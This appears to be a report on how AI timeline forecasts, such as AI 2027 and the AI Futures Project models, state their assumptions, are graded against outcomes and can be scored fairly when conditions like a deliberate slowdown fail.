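The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a separate best estimate of warming by the end of the century for each of five emissions scenarios, from 1.4°C to 4.4°C. It also gave a range within each scenario, such as 2.1°C to 3.5°C for the middle one. Readers can therefore see how much of the uncertainty comes from future emissions and how much from the climate's response to them. However, the IPCC attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and readers have supplied their own. For years, many scientists and journalists called the scenario with the highest emissions "business as usual". The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was misleading, because such high emissions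 had become unlikely.

The statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed "sensitivity auditing" in 2013 for models that governments use to make decisions. Besides varying a model's numbers, an auditor examines why the model was built, what its unstated assumptions are, whether the modellers overstated or understated the uncertainty, and whether the model answers the question officials have. One of Saltelli's rules is to look for the sensitive assumptions before critics find them. An audit of the AI 2027 timelines model might have caught the missing diminishing returns. Readers could still mistake an audit for a guarantee that the numbers are right.

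### What AI forecasters already publish

AI forecasting is ahead of most fields in letting readers change a model's assumptions. Epoch AI lets visitors adjust GATE's inputs, such as the pace of hardware improvement. The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of each forecaster's settings on its website, so readers can compare Kokotajlo's forecast from January 2026 with the one from August. But these sites have sliders only for factors in the model. For example, the AI Futures Project's model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and no slider on the site changes that.

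Some forecasters therefore publish their own view beside the model's output. In the December 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved the median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. He also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mostly to allow for automation of hardware and the wider economy.

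Lifland based the allowance for unknown errors on experience with the AI 2027 model. That model had put the median for Superhuman Coder at December 2028. Lifland had pushed it back to 2030, and by December 2025 the later date looked better. Lifland made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Unknown errors would probably make takeoff slower too, but Lifland thought there were stronger reasons to expect a faster one.

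This is good practice, but the post doesn't divide the delay of about a year and a half between unknown errors and data, so a reader wouldn't know how many months to subtract if data turned out to be plentiful. Lifland also treated unknown errors as a reason for later dates, but if the group's November forecast is right, they were a reason for earlier ones.

Brendan Halstead's adjustments in the AI Futures Project's August update are easier to use. The model leaves out automated chip research, and that research could rule out very long takeoffs, so Halstead assigned each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal probability. To account for hidden bottlenecks, Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months. These numbers are guesses, but a reader who disagrees with one can replace it without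 changing the rest.

The group's quarterly updates also give reasons for each change, though not always the size of each effect. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited new METR data, newly tested models, a faster doubling time and a lower requirement for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had lowered that requirement from a three-year time horizon to a one-year horizon because a new Claude model impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone accounts for about six months of the forecast's move from late 2029 to mid-2028.

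Kokotajlo had also written down in December what would change his mind. He would count AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and revenue only doubling as evidence for longer ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set similar triggers, such as AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. If METR's 27-hour figure doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks in less than six months.

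Besides the conditional questions described in the opening section, Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to challenge the core assumptions of the most influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and keep comparing predictions with outcomes. The closest example so far is a pseudonymous physicist who read the AI 2027 code. They also think the testers should be independent of the companies whose future is being forecast, which matters when the best data come from inside one of those companies.

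A forecast also needs a probability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to establish exactly what Anthropic had predicted in a forecast that Redwood expected to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. Some of Anthropic's statements used "we expect", which suggests more than 50%, while others used "could", which might mean 25%. If the predicted event hasn't happened by the forecast date, the "we expect" version was wrong, but there is only weak evidence against the "could" version.

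### A register for the 2027 forecast

A forecaster could put all this in one table, with a row for each condition. The table below does this for Lifland and colleagues' forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It draws on the forecast's opening summary, the group's earlier posts and METR's assessment of Anthropic. "Unknown" marks entries that these sources don't settle.

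| Factor | Value assumed | Stated? | Effect of changing it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowdown | None that is "substantial" | Yes | Up to about a year for American rules alone, longer for a treaty | A law, treaty or company pause; required size unknown |
| Anthropic's current pace | About twice the historical rate | Yes | At 1.3 times, the simplest method moves to between November 2027 and January 2028 | Benchmark scores return to the old trend |
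| AI's share of the acceleration | About 80% | Yes, as METR's guess | Unknown | A later assessment finds other causes |
| Computing power and investment | Unknown; in August, projections from December 2025 | In August | Unknown, probably small before 2028 | Leading companies' computing power falls below the projection |
| Training data | Improves in step with algorithms | In December and August | Somewhat later, in Lifland's judgement | Unknown |
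| Research bottlenecks | None that stops further acceleration | By METR | Unknown | AI does more of the research but models improve no faster |
| Software intelligence explosion | Happens, in one of the methods | Yes | Unknown | Each gain in capability speeds up research by less |
| War or disaster | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A leading company loses data centres or its supply of chips |

The dates in the second row come from a rough calculation. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, eight or ten months after the forecast. That improvement happened while Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If the true figure is 1.3 and the remaining distance is the same, the wait is 1.9 / 1.3 = 1.46 times as long, or about 12 to 15 months. Bot Mutiny gives the lowest figure in METR's alternative analyses as 1.1, which would move the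 date to between January and April 2028. An error that METR considers unsurprising could therefore change "likely in 2027" to roughly even odds.

A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens. Lifland and colleagues list its result beside those of methods without that condition. If someone gives the explosion a 60% chance, Davidson's model doesn't cover the other 40% of futures, so its date shouldn't be averaged with the rest.

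Most of the "unknown" entries are in the column for effects. The AI Futures Project could fill several of them in an afternoon by changing an input, preferably along with any linked inputs, and rerunning its model. The last column is harder to fill. METR was unusually open in publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people with full access might disagree about whether a condition had failed.

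Measuring progress is also becoming harder, as Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update. Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR would more or less have to give up on time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth just when the difference would matter most.

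The outcome needs a row too. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly by whether a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. No company has to make that choice or announce it. The forecast would be much easier to test if Lifland's group named in advance an outside assessor with the kind of access METR had.

### When a condition becomes an excuse

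Stated conditions can make a forecast impossible to refute. If no Superhuman AI Researcher appears by the end of 2027, someone can point to a lawsuit, a safety delay or a new regulation and say that the forecast's conditions weren't met.

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in scientific laws. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that an "all else equal" law is legitimate if whatever explains an exception also explains something else. For example, a chemist who blames a failed experiment on a contaminated flask should be able to detect the contamination in some other way. John Earman and John Roberts objected in 1999 that this test is too easy to pass. Even the silly law that, other things equal, spherical objects conduct electricity would pass, because the molecular structure of a rubber ball explains both why it fails to conduct and many other things about it. They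 concluded that a law with an open-ended clause makes no definite claim that anyone could test.

Pietroski and Rey's test would still help AI forecasting by ruling out invented excuses. A forecaster who blames a miss on a data shortage should be able to show other signs of the shortage, such as rising data prices or stalled models at several companies. But some real delay with other visible effects occurs every year, so a forecaster determined to excuse a miss will always find one.

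It is better to require that a condition be fixed in advance and that an outsider be able to check it. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" meets the first requirement but only partly meets the second, because reasonable people could disagree about "substantial". A checkable version might say that no law, treaty or agreement between companies cuts the leading developer's computing power for capabilities research by more than a quarter for three months or longer. Having specific numbers matters more than which numbers are chosen. Similarly, CBO's cut-off dates prevent arguments later, even though other dates would also be sensible.

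Having too many conditions can keep a forecast from being tested, even if each condition can be checked. Suppose a forecast has ten conditions, each with an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is only about 35%, so the forecast will probably never be tested. A forecaster should therefore also publish the probability that all the conditions will hold, which readers can score whether or not they do.

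### Scoring a forecast that may be void

Forecasting sites have a standard format for forecasts that depend on a condition. In a conditional question on Metaculus, for example, forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome if some event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the site annuls the question and nobody gains or loses points. Prediction markets that run conditional bets return the stakes in that case.

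Let *C* be the condition, *p* the published probability and *q* the true probability of the outcome when *C* holds. With the Brier score, where lower is better and a void forecast adds nothing,

expected score = P(*C*) × [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)].

The forecaster controls only *p*, and the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Voiding therefore doesn't reward dishonesty, as long as the forecaster can't influence *C*. But it gives the forecaster very little reward for care if *C* is unlikely.

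However, *q* is the probability in futures where nobody chose to slow down, while a full-speed model estimates the probability if nobody could slow down. In the earlier example with alarming and calm futures, these were 52% and 60% respectively. A modeller who honestly published 60% would score slightly worse than someone who published 52%, although both figures correctly answered different questions.

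The table shows how the rule applies to the 2027 forecast.

| | No substantial slowdown | Substantial slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 | Counts in the forecast's favour | Void |
| It doesn't arrive in 2027 | Counts against the forecast | Void |

Voiding the top right cell, where the milestone arrives despite a slowdown, discards evidence. The milestone would almost certainly have arrived without the slowdown too, so the forecast should get credit. The timing of a slowdown also matters. If governments act in December 2027, the forecast has already been tested fairly for eleven months.

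A forecast that assumes no slowdown can still be scored on the period before a slowdown begins. Medical researchers do the same when patients leave a trial early, using the data up to that point. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 20% chance by the end of June 2027 and 60% by the end of December, and a slowdown begins on 1 July. Readers can still score the 20%. This works if the slowdown has nothing to do with how close the milestone was. If governments act because a Superhuman AI Researcher is weeks away, the scoring leaves out the cases in which the milestone was about to be reached.

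Even a clear result is only weak evidence about which of two forecasters has better judgement if their probabilities are close. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Suppose that means 45%, and a member of the AI Futures Project says 60%. If the milestone is reached, the evidence favours the higher forecast by 60 to 45, or 1.33 to 1. If it isn't, the evidence favours the lower one by 55 to 40, or 1.38 to 1. Comparing the forecasters' judgement would take many smaller predictions that can be checked sooner.

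### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was mostly known for its date, but it also gave figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and much else.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted. The overall figure was about 0.65. As a rough illustration, the scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

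The overall figure was 58–66% when the graders averaged by category. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these a worse guide. The time-horizon grade also depended on which version of the forecast they used. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. A forecaster who hasn't saved a definite version of the forecast could choose between such grades afterwards.

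By August the group put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the rise came from new data, but the group also changed its method. It dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and graded AI's help with research separately for public and internal models. The difference between the two figures therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much progress sped up between February and August.

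The grading gives some clues about what went wrong. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest single training run, so a general shortage of chips can't explain the slower progress on benchmarks. AI's help with research was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, which means the original input was wrong. The scenario also expected the Chinese government to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened. China was still about seven months behind the leading American models, close to the predicted six, so the failed political assumption did little damage to that forecast.

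Converting the pace into a date again requires holding a factor fixed. The scenario's takeoff lasts all of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Dividing by 0.65 assumes that reality will stay behind by the same proportion, but by November AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

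### Forecasts that were too slow

A wider comparison points to the opposite error, underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasters against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

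| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
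| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

The forecasts were wrong about some things, but most forecasters correctly expected little effect from AI on employment or GDP by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

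Revenue also grew fast enough to count as evidence for shorter timelines under the rule Kokotajlo had set for himself. The leading company's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 (OpenAI) to around $65 billion in September 2026 (Anthropic), a rate of nearly fivefold a year. AI 2027 had forecast only $38 billion by then, so it underestimated revenue, although its forecasts were too fast on most other measures.

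Todd blames two mistakes for most of the misses in the early forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd couldn't tell whether that would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. The first mistake is a wrong input and the second is a wrong equation, so neither is a failed condition.

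Todd's scoring can't make this distinction for most of the other forecasters, because it records each person's number and the outcome but not their assumptions. The direction of the misses helps a little. A war, a chip shortage or strict regulation would have made forecasts too fast, so none of these can explain a forecast that was too slow. But some forecasters may have assumed less investment than companies actually made, or no help from AI in AI research. If so, a condition they hadn't written down did fail.

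Separating the two takes a third number besides the forecast and the outcome, which is what the model gives when someone runs it again with the conditions that actually occurred:

*Y* − *F*(*c*₀) = [*F*(*c*₁) − *F*(*c*₀)] + [*Y* − *F*(*c*₁)].

*Y* is the outcome, *F* is the model, *c*₀ is the set of assumed conditions and *c*₁ is the set that occurred. The first bracket is the part of the miss due to failed conditions. The second is the forecaster's own error, from wrong inputs or equations. For CBO's 2001 baseline, the brackets are roughly −$8.5 trillion and −$3.3 trillion.

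Neither the grading of AI 2027 nor Todd's comparison includes that third number. The grading comes closer because it includes a separate check of computing power. Crox's re-run of Davidson's model used the same technique, but it replaced growth rates that Davidson had tried to predict, so the resulting shift counts as error rather than a failed condition. With the AI Futures Project's dated settings, anyone could do this properly at the end of 2027 by loading the August 2026 forecast, entering the leading company's actual computing power and staff, and seeing how much of the miss remained.
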